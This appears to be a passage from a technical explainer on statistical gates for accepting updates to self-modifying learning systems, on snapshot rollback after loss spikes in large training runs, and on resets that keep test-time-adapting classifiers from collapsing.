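Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly every term cancels when the shares are added, and the first K shares sum to δ[1 − 1/(K + 1)]. This sum approaches δ as K grows. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083, the third 0.0042 and the tenth about 0.00045. The spam result above, with p = 0.0035, would pass if it came from one of the first three tests, but not from the fourth.

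The tests need not be independent, so it is fine that each candidate depends on earlier decisions. But each test's error rate must stay within its level whatever happened before it. The gate must therefore fix the candidate, the level and the rules of the test before it draws the examples. A failed test still uses up its share of the error budget. An operator who starts a new 5% budget every month has a total limit of 60% for the year.

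An operator who knows there will be only ten tests can give each one δ/10, or 0.005. That is a fifth of what the first test gets under the shrinking schedule, but 11 times what the tenth gets.

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting even one bad update, because an accepted update stays in the system and later ones build on it. This is stricter than limiting the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. Their reason for the stricter standard is weaker when the operator can detect a bad update and roll it back.

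### Evidence that can be checked at any time

The coin-toss test assumes the gate fixed the number of examples beforehand. On a live system, examples arrive one at a time, and the operator wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Checking the p-value after every example and stopping when it falls below 0.05 no longer limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. Even when the two versions are equally good, the p-value fluctuates, and with enough checks it will fall below any fixed level.

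A betting score avoids this problem. Let X be +1 when only the candidate is right, −1 when only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The score starts at 1, and each example multiplies it by 1 + λX, where λ is a bet size between 0 and 1 that the gate sets before scoring the example. With λ = 0.2, the score is multiplied by 1.2 when only the candidate is right and by 0.8 when only the incumbent is right.

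If the candidate is no better, X averages zero or less, so the expected score can never rise above 1. The score therefore has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, because if the chance were higher, stopping at 40 would give an expected score above 1. More generally, Ville's inequality says that such a score reaches 1/α with probability at most α, however often the gate checks it. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the score reaches 1/α_k. With δ = 0.05, the score must reach 40 in the first test, 120 in the second and 2,200 in the tenth.

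A test that can stop early may need stronger evidence to accept an update. In the spam example, 24 wins and eight losses give a final score of 1.2²⁴ × 0.8⁸ ≈ 13, which is too low even for the first test. A bet of 0.5 would have given about 66 and passed. But the gate cannot switch to that bet after seeing the results, because picking the highest-scoring bet afterwards voids the guarantee.

When the bet is well matched to the improvement, the score grows roughly exponentially, so reaching a threshold of 2,200 takes about twice as many examples as reaching a threshold of 40. The shrinking budget is therefore manageable if the gate can keep collecting evidence, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the number of examples per test is capped.

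### Statistical Gödel Machines

Statistical Gödel Machines, by Wu and colleagues, combines these parts. In the September 2026 revision, a proposer generates a candidate from the incumbent, and a quick screening test on a few examples discards the least promising candidates. Those that pass undergo a confirmation test on fresh evidence, at the next level in the error budget. A candidate that passes this second test becomes the incumbent, and the proposer generates the next candidate from it. If every confirmation test is valid, the probability that the gate ever accepts an update that brings no improvement is at most δ. As long as the objective also stays the same, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the incumbent's true performance never falls.

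#### A task with known answers

To count false acceptances exactly, Wu and colleagues built a task in which they know the true value of every update. The system approximates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and an update changes how many intervals it uses. Its true score is the share of the 36 areas that it gets right to within a set tolerance. The gate sees only its results on randomly drawn curves. The researchers simulated 2,000 complete sequences of updates, called trajectories. At a tolerance of 0.001, the results were:

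| Rule for accepting | Trajectories with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| Screening only | 76.50% | 75.82% | about 320 |
| Confirmation, same level for each test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation, error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The gate with the error budget made no false acceptances in 2,000 trajectories, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.19%. It used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Under screening, every trajectory with a false acceptance contained a truly harmful update, yet the average final score was less than two points lower, so later updates probably repaired much of the damage.

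The budget itself added nothing here. A confirmation test that used the same level each time also made no errors, scored very slightly higher and needed fewer evaluations. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone also made no false acceptances, and it reached the same final score as the full gate, 60.96%, with less than a third of the evaluations.

#### What the budget prevents, and what it costs

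A second simulation tests the budget over 40 rounds with noisier evidence. Each candidate produces a strong gain, a weak gain of 0.05, no change or a loss of 0.10. The gate receives a series of results, each +1 or −1, whose average equals the true gain. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 trajectories in each of four settings, with strong gains of either 0.10 or 0.25.

With the error budget, between 0.15% and 0.20% of trajectories contained a false acceptance, compared with between 3.35% and 3.95% when each test used a fixed level of 0.05. Nearly all of this difference came from updates with no effect. Even without the budget, at most one trajectory in 2,000 contained a harmful update.

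The budget also blocked useful updates. In one setting where strong gains were 0.25, each trajectory produced about 18 useful candidates. With the budget, the gate accepted an average of 5.0 of them instead of 5.4 and used about 20% more evidence. When strong gains were only 0.10, it accepted 0.3 with the budget and 1.3 without, and the budget reduced the total improvement from 0.121 to 0.031. The budget wasn't worth using for this learner, since it blocked most of the progress to avoid updates that would mostly have done no harm. The fixed level stayed under 5% in these runs, but it isn't guaranteed to do so over a longer series.

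Wu and colleagues also calculated the gate's *power*, the probability that it accepts an update that truly helps. The calculation assumes a gain of 0.10, which means that 55% of results favour the candidate. The gate checks the score after 32, 128 and 512 results, and stops testing if it has not accepted the update by then.

| Confirmation test | Level | Score needed | Power | Highest power any valid test could have |
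|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level, no budget | 0.05 | 20 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First test in the budget | 0.025 | 40 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 0.0083 | 120 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 0.00003 | 32,800 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A candidate with a gain of 0.10 must also pass the screening test, which it does only 39% of the time. Its overall chance of acceptance is therefore 11.2% at the fixed level and 1.8% at the tenth test in the budget.

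The last column shows that the betting score wastes some of the evidence. The bet of 0.2 is too large for a gain of 0.10, so the losses slightly outweigh the wins and the score does not tend to grow. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores from six bet sizes, but this had even lower power at the tenth test, 1.7%. With 512 results, no choice of bet could raise the power there above 14.6%. The best fixed bet for this gain is 0.1, and at its average rate of growth the score would take about 1,500 results to reach 2,200. A gate that has to detect small improvements late in the sequence needs more evidence, whatever test it uses.

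#### A run on a neural network

The revision also reports two decisions about a real learner. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They then trained three copies for 20 more epochs, each at a different learning rate. One copy kept the original rate to show the effect of extra training alone. They used a separate set of images to choose the most promising copy.

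To confirm the choice, the gate drew 25,000 images at random, with repeats allowed, from a reserved pool of 49,968. Only the chosen copy was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, so the copy's accuracy was 11.9 percentage points higher. The gate accepted the copy, which became the starting point for three new ones.

The best candidate had gained 0.43 points on the images used for selection. In confirmation, there were 401 draws that only the candidate got right and 405 that only the incumbent got right, so the gate rejected the candidate. A test at the usual 0.05 level would also have rejected it, so the decision doesn't depend on the error budget.

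Afterwards, Wu and colleagues scored every version on 12,804 images not used in any decision. The accepted update had raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%. The copy with the original learning rate reached only 68.76%, so most of the gain came from changing the rate. The refused candidate scored 77.39%, which suggests that refusing it sacrificed very little accuracy. Each confirmation took about 32 seconds, compared with about four hours for all the training, so gathering the evidence added little time where labelled images were plentiful. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but it included only two decisions, too few to show how often the procedure errs.

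The revision also no longer counts several successes that the 2025 version reported. On CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, the earlier version reported an accepted gain of 5.51 percentage points, but that figure used a different baseline. The 30 properly matched pairs of training runs show a gain of 1.54 points. On the easier CIFAR-10, 30 pairs gave an average gain of 2.2 points, but one of the lower bounds was −66. A bound that allows any two runs to differ by up to 100 points can't confirm a small gain from so few pairs. Repeating whole training runs is much slower than scoring two finished models on 25,000 images, so gates that test a training method rather than a particular model will often lack enough evidence.

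### What a passed test does not cover

Passing a test is evidence only about an update's average score on one measure and one source of examples. If the measure is wrong, a stricter test only gives stronger evidence about the wrong quantity. For example, a mail filter that scores well by blocking all unfamiliar senders may pass a test of overall accuracy, even though its users would not have chosen that test. A gate that allows updates to be "no more than slightly worse" can also approve a long run of small losses, known as creep.

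Averages can also hide serious harm. The accepted ImageNet-100 update caused new errors on 954 of the 25,000 draws, which the test subtracted from the 3,941 improvements. In a medical system, one new error might outweigh many improvements. Weighting errors by severity helps only if the severe cases appear in the test. A kind of email that makes up one in 10,000 messages will be missing from a test of 1,000 messages about 90% of the time.

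*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem for agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. These agents learn from their failures, so an update may fix failed tasks but break others that the agent used to complete. The paper's gate measures the two groups separately and accepts an update only if the gain on failed tasks exceeds the largest loss allowed on the rest. For example, if the agent fails 20% of its tasks and the average reward on the other 80% may change by at most 0.01, the repairs must add more than 0.008 to the overall average. Because the gate limits only average losses, it can still accept an update that causes rare but severe failures.

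The test examples must also stay separate from the learner. Wu and colleagues searched for exact duplicates across their training and test images and removed 77 suspect images, but they do not claim to have found every near-duplicate. Their two confirmation tests drew from the same pool of images. This is valid for claims about that pool, because each test makes new random draws after the candidate is fixed. But over many rounds, a learner that receives the results could improve on those images without getting better at recognising images in general. The problem is harder when an agent produces its own training data and tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends Wu and colleagues' gate to such agents, but only conjectures that it remains valid for them. Sengupta left this gate out of his live programming experiments because it took too long.

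Finally, passing the test is little evidence of how an update will perform on examples unlike those tested. Thomas and colleagues assume that the environment does not change, though they note that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily because it does. In Cai and colleagues' theory, the guaranteed gains from successive updates add up while the mix of tasks stays the same. When the mix changes, they subtract the accumulated size of the change from the total, so a large enough shift can cancel the guarantee even if every test was correct when it was run. Wu and colleagues note that dividing time into periods, each with its own error budget, does not solve the problem, because each period still needs examples that represent current conditions.

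## Restoring a saved state

Even a strict gate lets some harmful updates through, and some faults show up only after long use. In either case, the supervisor has to restore the system from a snapshot. The snapshot often needs to include more than the parameters, because other stored values also affect how the system behaves and learns.

### What a snapshot must hold

Besides the parameters, a full snapshot of a learning system holds:

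| Part of the state | What goes wrong if the snapshot lacks it |
|---|---|
| Optimiser state | Leftover averages keep pushing the parameters the wrong way, or fresh ones make the first steps too long |
| Position in the data, and the state of the random-number generator | The learner repeats some examples and skips others, and engineers can't replay the fault to study it |
| Running statistics, such as the average input that a layer subtracts before using its weights | The old weights receive inputs on a scale they did not learn from |
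| Stored memories, such as notes or saved examples that the system looks up | Bad entries from the faulty period keep influencing its answers |
| Versions of connected parts, such as the code that splits text into tokens | The old weights misread inputs in the new format |

Leftover optimiser state can have a large effect. Suppose Adam, with its usual settings, has long received a steady gradient g for one parameter and then receives a single faulty gradient of 300g. Its average of recent gradients, m, jumps from g to 30.9g, and the square root of its average of squared gradients, √v, from g to about 9.5g. The supervisor detects the fault and restores the parameters, but leaves m and v as they are.

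The next gradient is normal, but the step is 2.9 times the usual length and goes in the direction of the refused update, because m still consists mostly of the faulty gradient. Fifty steps later, m is almost back to normal but v is not, so the restored system learns very slowly, with steps only about an eighth of their usual length. After 1,000 steps they are still only about a sixth of it.

Clearing m and v causes a different problem. Adam corrects for averages that start at zero, so its first step moves every parameter by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. Steps are usually much shorter, because fluctuating gradients partly cancel in m. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence handled this in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on training six language models. When the team switched the largest model to new data partway through training, it discarded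 the optimiser state, restarted the learning rate at a ten-thousandth of its peak and raised it over 1,000 steps.

If the gate compares candidates with an average of past measurements, that average should be restored along with the system, but the gate should keep its current count of tests run. If a gate had used ten shares of its error budget and its count were restored from a snapshot taken at the third test, it would use the fourth share again, and the total could exceed the limit.

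### A controller that checks every step

Or (2026), in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, describes a controller that takes a snapshot after every accepted update. It keeps a probe set of 16 examples and a moving average, ŷ, of the loss on them. Each step goes as follows:

1. The optimiser computes a candidate: new parameters and a new optimiser state.
2. The controller measures the candidate's average loss on the probe set, y.
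3. If y − ŷ is no more than a tolerance τ, the controller accepts the candidate and saves it as the new snapshot. It also updates the average to (1 − r)ŷ + ry, where r is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Otherwise, it restores the parameters and optimiser state from the snapshot and leaves ŷ unchanged.

For example, if ŷ is 0.80, τ is 0.10 and r is 0.1, a candidate with a probe loss of 0.85 passes and the average moves to 0.805, while a candidate with a loss of 2.40 fails. The paper does not report the values of τ and r used in the experiments, although they determine how often the controller intervenes.

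The snapshot in this algorithm is always the state from which the optimiser made its latest proposal, so the controller never goes back more than one step. Its rollback is in effect a veto that also cancels the change to the optimiser state. The saved state, which Or calls "safe", is only the last one accepted. If a harmful update passes the test, the controller immediately saves the damaged system over the good one. The rule also allows a slow decline, because ŷ follows the accepted measurements.

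A probe set of only 16 examples will miss some harm. CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the experiments, has ten equally common categories of image. If an engineer picks the probe set at random, a given category has a 19% chance of being absent, and the system could then forget it without affecting y. However, the small probe set adds only roughly 4% to the computation, because training uses 128 examples per step and the backward pass that computes gradients typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass. The controller also needs memory for a second copy of the parameters and optimiser state.

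To test recovery, Or trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 250 steps and multiplied its gradients by 300 for ten steps, starting at step 120. For each of 20 random seeds, he ran this with and without the controller, using the same starting weights and order of examples. Without the controller, the probe loss rose sharply and fell slowly, at speeds that varied widely between runs. With it, the peak was lower and recovery was faster and more uniform. A small transformer that predicted the next character in artificial text gave similar results. He presents these results as curves, without numbers for the size of the improvement.

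The fault favours the controller because it is sudden and affects every parameter, so even a tiny probe set will detect it. It also impairs a run without the controller for longer than the ten steps. With Adam's usual settings and steady gradients, v would still be so large at step 250 that each step would be about a sixtieth of its normal length. Some of the slow recovery therefore probably came from the optimiser's memory, which supports saving that memory but makes the difference between the runs look larger. Norm clipping would also have removed much of the amplification, and Or reports no comparison with it. The manuscript, from a company called ArtificialGate, has not been peer reviewed, and Or describes the injected fault as a diagnostic test that does not represent the range of natural failures.

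### Loss spikes in large training runs

Developers of large language models have long used rollback to deal with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. According to *COPUS* (2026), Chowdhery and colleagues saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Each time, they returned to a snapshot from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The developers of another model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

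Many spikes need no rollback. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model, describes letting training continue through a narrow spike but rolling back after a cluster of wide ones. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, an automatic monitor made this distinction. The loss was normally about 0.9. Every half hour, the monitor checked for ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted training from the last snapshot before the trouble, which was at most 250 steps earlier. The thresholds are fixed, so engineers have to change them if the normal loss shifts.

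In one case, the loss began to climb at step 84,114, reached 5.4, and was still above normal more than 400 steps later. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the new run passed the same steps without trouble. The team went back beyond the latest snapshot 40 times, by up to 4,217 steps. During the first phase of training, 184 of the 267 spikes occurred in steps that the team later discarded, so they didn't affect the final model.

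Clipping did not prevent these spikes. The K2 Team clipped gradients throughout, and the limit took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase. Unusually large gradients were a measurable warning sign only in the last ten steps before a spike, and the team notes that these may already be part of the spike. With so little warning, a supervisor can do little except recover afterwards.

### Why the same fault can return

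Repeating a training step with the same parameters, optimiser state, data and random numbers gives almost exactly the same result. A replay from a more complete snapshot may therefore reproduce the original fault more closely.

This happened to the K2-Horizon model near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but the loss soon spiked again. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. Training got past this point only after engineers restarted it from step 196,000. The problem returned about a thousand steps later, and the monitor restarted training from the same snapshot more than 40 times before rolling back slightly further got past it.

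The K2 Team does not explain why going further back helped. Tiny rounding differences may have had more time to grow, so that the model reached the dangerous stretch in a slightly different state. Liu and colleagues' paired runs separated after very small disturbances, which shows that this can happen. The K2 Team deliberately allows the repeated restarts because they alert an engineer to a bad snapshot.

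To avoid a repeat more reliably, the supervisor has to change whatever caused the fault, and the cause varies. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to faulty data, including passages of one token repeated throughout. Skipping such passages should help, although the developers left them in because they were hard to remove. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes that the researchers could not trace to any particular example. They prevented them by changing the network's design and making the optimiser forget old squared gradients sooner.

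Experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) suggest that skipping data often does not remove the cause of a spike. The researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average, and restored the optimiser to its state one or two steps earlier. This delayed the spikes but did not stop them. The researchers concluded that the instability lay in the parameters and optimiser state.

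*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes one way this instability can build up. Before each of seven spikes in a small language model, v shrank by about 0.1% per step in some layers. Since Adam divides by √v, a small v makes updates too large when gradients grow again. At that rate v takes about 700 steps to halve, so exactly restoring a snapshot from 100 steps before a spike would bring back most of the problem.

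*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes combining rollback with a change to the learning process. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, divided into many subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Simple rollbacks helped only temporarily. The developers found that the spikes always accompanied extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make these values worse. After a spike, their system now rolls back a short way and has the router use slightly older parameters than the rest of the network, then returns to normal training after a while. This mode adds about 20% to training time while it is on, but little overall because it is rarely needed. The developers also limit the extreme values directly, and say they do not fully understand why either measure works.

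A system that learns from live users does not have to replay the same data after a rollback, because new examples keep arriving. But if the fault came from something lasting, such as a new spam campaign that confuses a spam filter, the next examples may cause it again, so the operator still needs to find the cause before resuming learning.

### Keeping snapshots long enough

A rollback is useful only if the operator still has a snapshot from before the fault. Suppose a mail filter saves a snapshot every 1,000 steps and keeps the latest five. A harmful update occurs at step 20,400, and a user reports the damage at step 27,400. By then the oldest snapshot is from step 23,000, so all five contain the damage.

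In general, if a system saves a snapshot every S steps and keeps k of them, the oldest is between (k − 1)S and kS steps old. To cover a delay of D steps before anyone notices a fault, the operator needs

k ≥ D/S + 1

For a delay of 7,000 steps, that means eight snapshots. Spacing the older ones further apart takes less storage. With the same five places, the filter could keep the latest three snapshots from the 1,000-step series and two from a series taken every 8,000 steps. At step 27,400 it would have steps 27,000, 26,000, 25,000, 24,000 and 16,000, the last of which predates the fault. The oldest snapshot would always be at least 8,000 steps old. However, returning to step 16,000 discards 11,400 steps of learning, including 4,400 from before the fault.

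Operators don't keep every snapshot because that would take too much storage. A full snapshot holds three numbers for every parameter, namely its value and Adam's m and v. At four bytes per number, one snapshot of the largest K2-Horizon model would take about 4.5 terabytes, and saving one every 250 steps over 450,000 steps would take about 8 petabytes. The K2 Team deletes most older snapshots but usually keeps one from every 5,000 steps. One of its smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, once needed a rollback of 22,124 steps.

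The operator must also determine which saved state is sound. If the damage persists once it appears, a search can start with the middle snapshot and discard half of the remaining candidates after each test, so forty snapshots need about six tests. The test has to measure the damage directly, because training loss may not reveal it. While training a K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion parameters, the K2 Team found one snapshot that scored about 28 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test and 15 points lower on a mathematics test, with no spike in the training loss. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. A supervisor that judged snapshots by their training loss could have chosen that snapshot for users.

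Subtracting only the harmful update, to keep the rest of the learning, rarely works because the learner computed every later update from parameters that the harmful one had already changed. If the operator has kept the training examples, it is better to restore the old snapshot and retrain on the examples, leaving out the suspect ones and passing each new update through the gate. This takes little time for a word-based spam filter but can take days for a large network. A system can also permanently keep its original state as a last resort, as many models that adapt to unlabelled data do.

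### Rolling back a robot's skills

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests rollback on a simulated robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. A new version of a module first goes through compatibility checks and isolated tests. It then runs in "shadow" mode, where it receives the same live inputs as the current version but doesn't control the arm. If it passes, it replaces the current version, and a monitor can later restore the old one.

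Over six rounds of upgrades, the researchers compared this process with installing every new version immediately. The full process ended with 67.4% of tasks successful and no unsafe activations. Immediate installation reached 72.9%, but 60% of its activations were unsafe by the last round. Keeping the original modules gave 65.5%, so the full process lost most of the average gain from upgrading, although the differences in success are uncertain with 15 runs. The researchers built the faulty versions to violate the properties that their checks measure, so real faults may be harder to catch.

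The rollback test involved installing a new version and then disturbing the robot with sensor noise, a different distribution of objects, delayed motors, or all three together. Rollback succeeded in 191 of 240 attempts (79.6%), and the rates for the four kinds of disturbance were all between 78% and 82%.

An attempt counted as a success if it restored a safe, working state, even if the robot performed worse than before. Qin and colleagues report that unsafe behaviour stayed low and that task success "partially recovers" after a rollback, but they give no figure for the recovery. A full recovery would be surprising, because rollback only removes the bad update, and the old module still faces the same noisy sensors and slow motors as the new one.

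Rollback was easier in simulation than it would be on a real robot, because the simulator can restore a state instantly. A real arm might first have to let go of an object and move to a safe position. Even in simulation, about one rollback attempt in five failed. Qin and colleagues list several possible causes, including corrupted state, mismatched software and a late trigger, but they don't say how many failures each one caused.

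An update can also remove something that rollback depends on. In their example, a new grasping module succeeds more often but uses 40% more force and skips a check of the object's alignment. Each movement stays within the safety limits, but rollback relied on the alignment check. The gate therefore tests whether the system could still recover from a new version before installing it. Using recorded runs rather than a new experiment, they estimate that rollback success would fall from 79.6% to 58.3% without this test.

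### What a rollback leaves unchanged

A rollback does not undo the system's effects on the outside world, such as the crushed object and the deleted mail mentioned earlier. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but it could not take back the answers that users had already read.

The restored system may also be unprepared for the situation the faulty version left behind. If a robot goes back to an earlier module while holding a glass, the old module may start by opening the gripper. An operator therefore has to put the robot and its software into compatible states. Luo and colleagues note that resetting a physical experiment may require a person or a separate control program, whereas a digital one can often restart with a fresh process. Wear and changes in calibration also remain after the software is restored, so an old controller may no longer suit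 the machine on which it passed its tests.

Effects outside the system can also return through its data. Suppose a faulty filter hides a colleague's messages for a week. The user never sees them, so never marks them as wanted. If the operator restores the filter but lets it learn from that week's records, it can drift back towards the same mistake because those corrections are missing. Operators need to check the restored memories and training records as carefully as the weights.

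The operator can repair some effects with separate actions, such as releasing hidden mail or refunding a mistaken charge. This requires the system to record what it did and which version did it. If an effect can't be repaired, the operator has to delay or prevent it. For example, a mail filter can hold suspected spam for 30 days before deleting it, which gives users time to report mistakes.

Shadow mode goes further because the new version has no control over the robot and so leaves nothing to undo. In Qin and colleagues' tests, shadow mode accounted for 40% of the problems detected before installation, and the isolated tests had missed all of that 40%. But the current version still controls the robot, so shadow mode cannot fully show what the new version's actions would lead to. Some of their effects can be observed only once the new version has control, when its mistakes may already be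 permanent.

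## Resets in models that adapt to unlabelled data

Most of the gates and rollbacks described above use examples with known answers to judge whether a system has become worse. A classifier of camera pictures rarely has such examples, because nobody labels the pictures as they arrive. *Test-time adaptation* lets such a classifier adjust itself to unlabelled pictures after release, for example when fog or a failing sensor makes them differ from its training pictures. A supervisor can't count the classifier's mistakes without labels, so it relies on indirect signs of trouble. The usual remedy is a reset, which returns some or all of the parameters to their values in the original model.

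### Learning from its own guesses

Many of these methods train the model to be more confident. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The sum runs over the classes. Entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability, and highest when every class is equally likely. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. For each batch of pictures, the model takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy. The step usually changes only the parameters that rescale and shift signals between layers. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, these are about 53,000 of the 25.5 million parameters.

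The correct answer does not appear in the formula. With two classes, let p be the probability of the favoured class and z = log(p/(1 − p)). The step raises z in proportion to p(1 − p)z, so it always makes the favoured class more likely, right or wrong. This push is about 0.10 at p = 0.6 and 0.20 at p = 0.9, but less than 0.001 at p = 0.9999. Errors can therefore feed on themselves:

1. The model gives a foggy photograph of a wolf a 60% chance of being a husky, and the update raises that probability.
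2. The update changes settings that the model uses for every picture, so other foggy pictures also shift towards "husky".
3. The next batch contains more husky predictions, made with more confidence, so the push towards "husky" gets stronger.
4. Eventually the model assigns almost every picture to a few classes. It is now so confident that the push has nearly vanished, and later pictures barely change it.

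Researchers call this *model collapse*. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes recovery as nearly impossible without a reset. The learner's own loss doesn't reveal the collapse, because entropy keeps falling throughout.

Their main benchmark is Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which applies artificial noise, blur, weather and other alterations to photographs from 1,000 classes. Each stream contains about 7.5 million photographs, and one alteration fades out as the next fades in. The benchmark has three levels, on which an unadapted ResNet-50 classifies 33.9%, 16.9% and 1.3% of photographs correctly. On the hardest level, CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues tracked a model's predictions of ten classes as it adapted using a method with no protection against collapse. The model predicted a wide range of classes at first, then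 abruptly stopped predicting any of the ten. Its accuracy over the nine CCC-Hard streams was 0.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

### Early remedies

Tent, a 2021 method, lowers entropy as described above and has no safeguard. Later studies often use it as the example of a method that collapses. Niu, Wu and colleagues found in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) that a model adapting this way can get worse when it learns from the pictures with the most uncertain predictions. They also found that adapting a model to altered pictures lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones.

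Their method, EATA, skips pictures whose prediction entropy H is above a threshold E₀ or whose predictions are close to the recent average. It multiplies the loss on each remaining picture by exp(E₀ − H), which is about 2.7 when the entropy is 1 below the threshold. Because EATA scales losses up, it has more than attenuation-only authority. It gives the most weight to the most confident predictions, whether or not they are right.

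EATA also adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters θ⁰:

Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

EATA estimates the importance ωᵢ of parameter i as its average squared gradient on a small set of ordinary pictures, using the model's own answers as labels. If parameters with importance 100 and 1 each move by 0.1, their penalties are 1 and 0.01. In Lim and colleagues' re-runs, the penalty raised accuracy on the medium level of CCC from 19.0% to 39.2%, but the model still collapsed to 0.8% accuracy on CCC-Hard.

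CoTTA (2022) restores a random selection of weights to their original values as it adapts. If it restored each weight with a 1% chance at every step, a learned change would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps. CoTTA also learns from predictions averaged over several altered copies of each picture. In the same re-runs, CoTTA scored 17.5% on the easiest level, about half the accuracy of the unadapted model.

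SAR (2023) resets the model when its predictions become extremely confident. By then the model may already have collapsed. When Lim and colleagues added only this trigger to a newer method, its accuracy on one CCC-Hard stream fell from 11.8% to 5.3%.

RDumb (2023) restores every parameter after every 1,000 batches, without trying to detect collapse. Between resets, it adapts using EATA's picture selection but not its penalty. On CCC-Hard it scored 9.8%, against 2.0% for SAR and 1.5% for CoTTA, and on the easiest level it matched EATA. These results raised doubts about how much more elaborate safeguards had achieved.

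ROID (2024) moves the parameters a small part of the way back towards their original values at each step instead of resetting them. It scored 12.5% on CCC-Hard. Adding RDumb's timer raised this to 15.4% but slightly lowered accuracy on the two easier levels.

### Choosing when and how much to reset

Lim and colleagues measured accuracy just after each of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy over the next ten batches, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points, and the model then needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier level. On average, a reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the short term, even though resetting on a timer raised overall accuracy from 0.3% to 9.8%. The benefit comes from preventing a later collapse, so a gate based on accuracy over the next ten batches would reject many useful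 resets.

Their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for predictions concentrated on a few classes. It averages the model's raw scores over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities p̂, and computes

C = Σ p̂_c log p̂_c

This is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.9 when the probabilities are equal and rises towards 0 as the probability concentrates on one class. Averaging the raw scores preserves the influence of confident predictions. When Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell to 0.7%.

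ASR resets the model when C rises above a threshold. For ResNet-50, the threshold starts at −6.2. After each batch that does not trigger a reset, it moves a fraction 0.15(1 − φ) of the way towards the current C, where φ is the share of pictures that the adapted and original models classify differently. After a reset, the threshold returns to −6.2.

Suppose C is usually −6.6 and the two models disagree on 97% of pictures. After about 450 batches, the gap between the threshold and the usual value has shrunk from 0.39 to 0.05, so a batch only slightly more concentrated than normal triggers a reset. Resets therefore depend partly on how long the model has been running, and even a healthy model will eventually be reset. Lim and colleagues argue that such resets are mostly useful, because a batch with concentrated predictions would have produced a biased update. In one test, lowering the threshold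 caused more unnecessary resets but improved accuracy.

When ASR resets the model, it restores only part of it. The share of layers that it restores, counting from the output, is

r = 0.5 + 20 × (C − threshold)

up to a maximum of 1. If C exceeds the threshold by 0.01, ASR restores the last 70% of the layers, and from 0.025 it restores them all. It starts at the output because wrong labels damage those layers first.

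To recover useful learning that the reset erased, ASR adds a penalty like EATA's, but it pulls important parameters towards an average of their past *adapted* values. Between resets, ASR averages the values from all steps equally, so the last steps before a reset, which are the most likely to be corrupted, have little influence. At each reset, it blends this average into a long-term record, giving the new average a weight of 10%. The penalty's strength is 5φ², so it grows as the adapted and original models disagree more.

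Lim and colleagues tested the recovery on a stream that repeats four kinds of alteration 20 times. By the last round, ROID with ASR reached 43.0% accuracy, against 41.2% without the recovery penalty and 38.0% for ROID alone. The record is useful only if the values in it are sound. When they delayed each reset until C exceeded the threshold by 0.01, average accuracy over the 20 rounds fell from 41.6% to 38.1%.

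They also replaced ASR's timing rule with fixed intervals, testing one stream from each level of CCC:

- every 1,000 batches: 7.7% average accuracy;
- every 10,000: 35.1%;
- every 20,000: 35.9%;
- every 50,000: 34.8%;
- ASR's own timing: 38.3%.

The result at 1,000 batches is odd because ROID with RDumb's full reset at the same interval scored 34.5% on these streams. Some other part of ASR must therefore work badly with frequent resets, so the comparison probably overstates the danger of a short interval.

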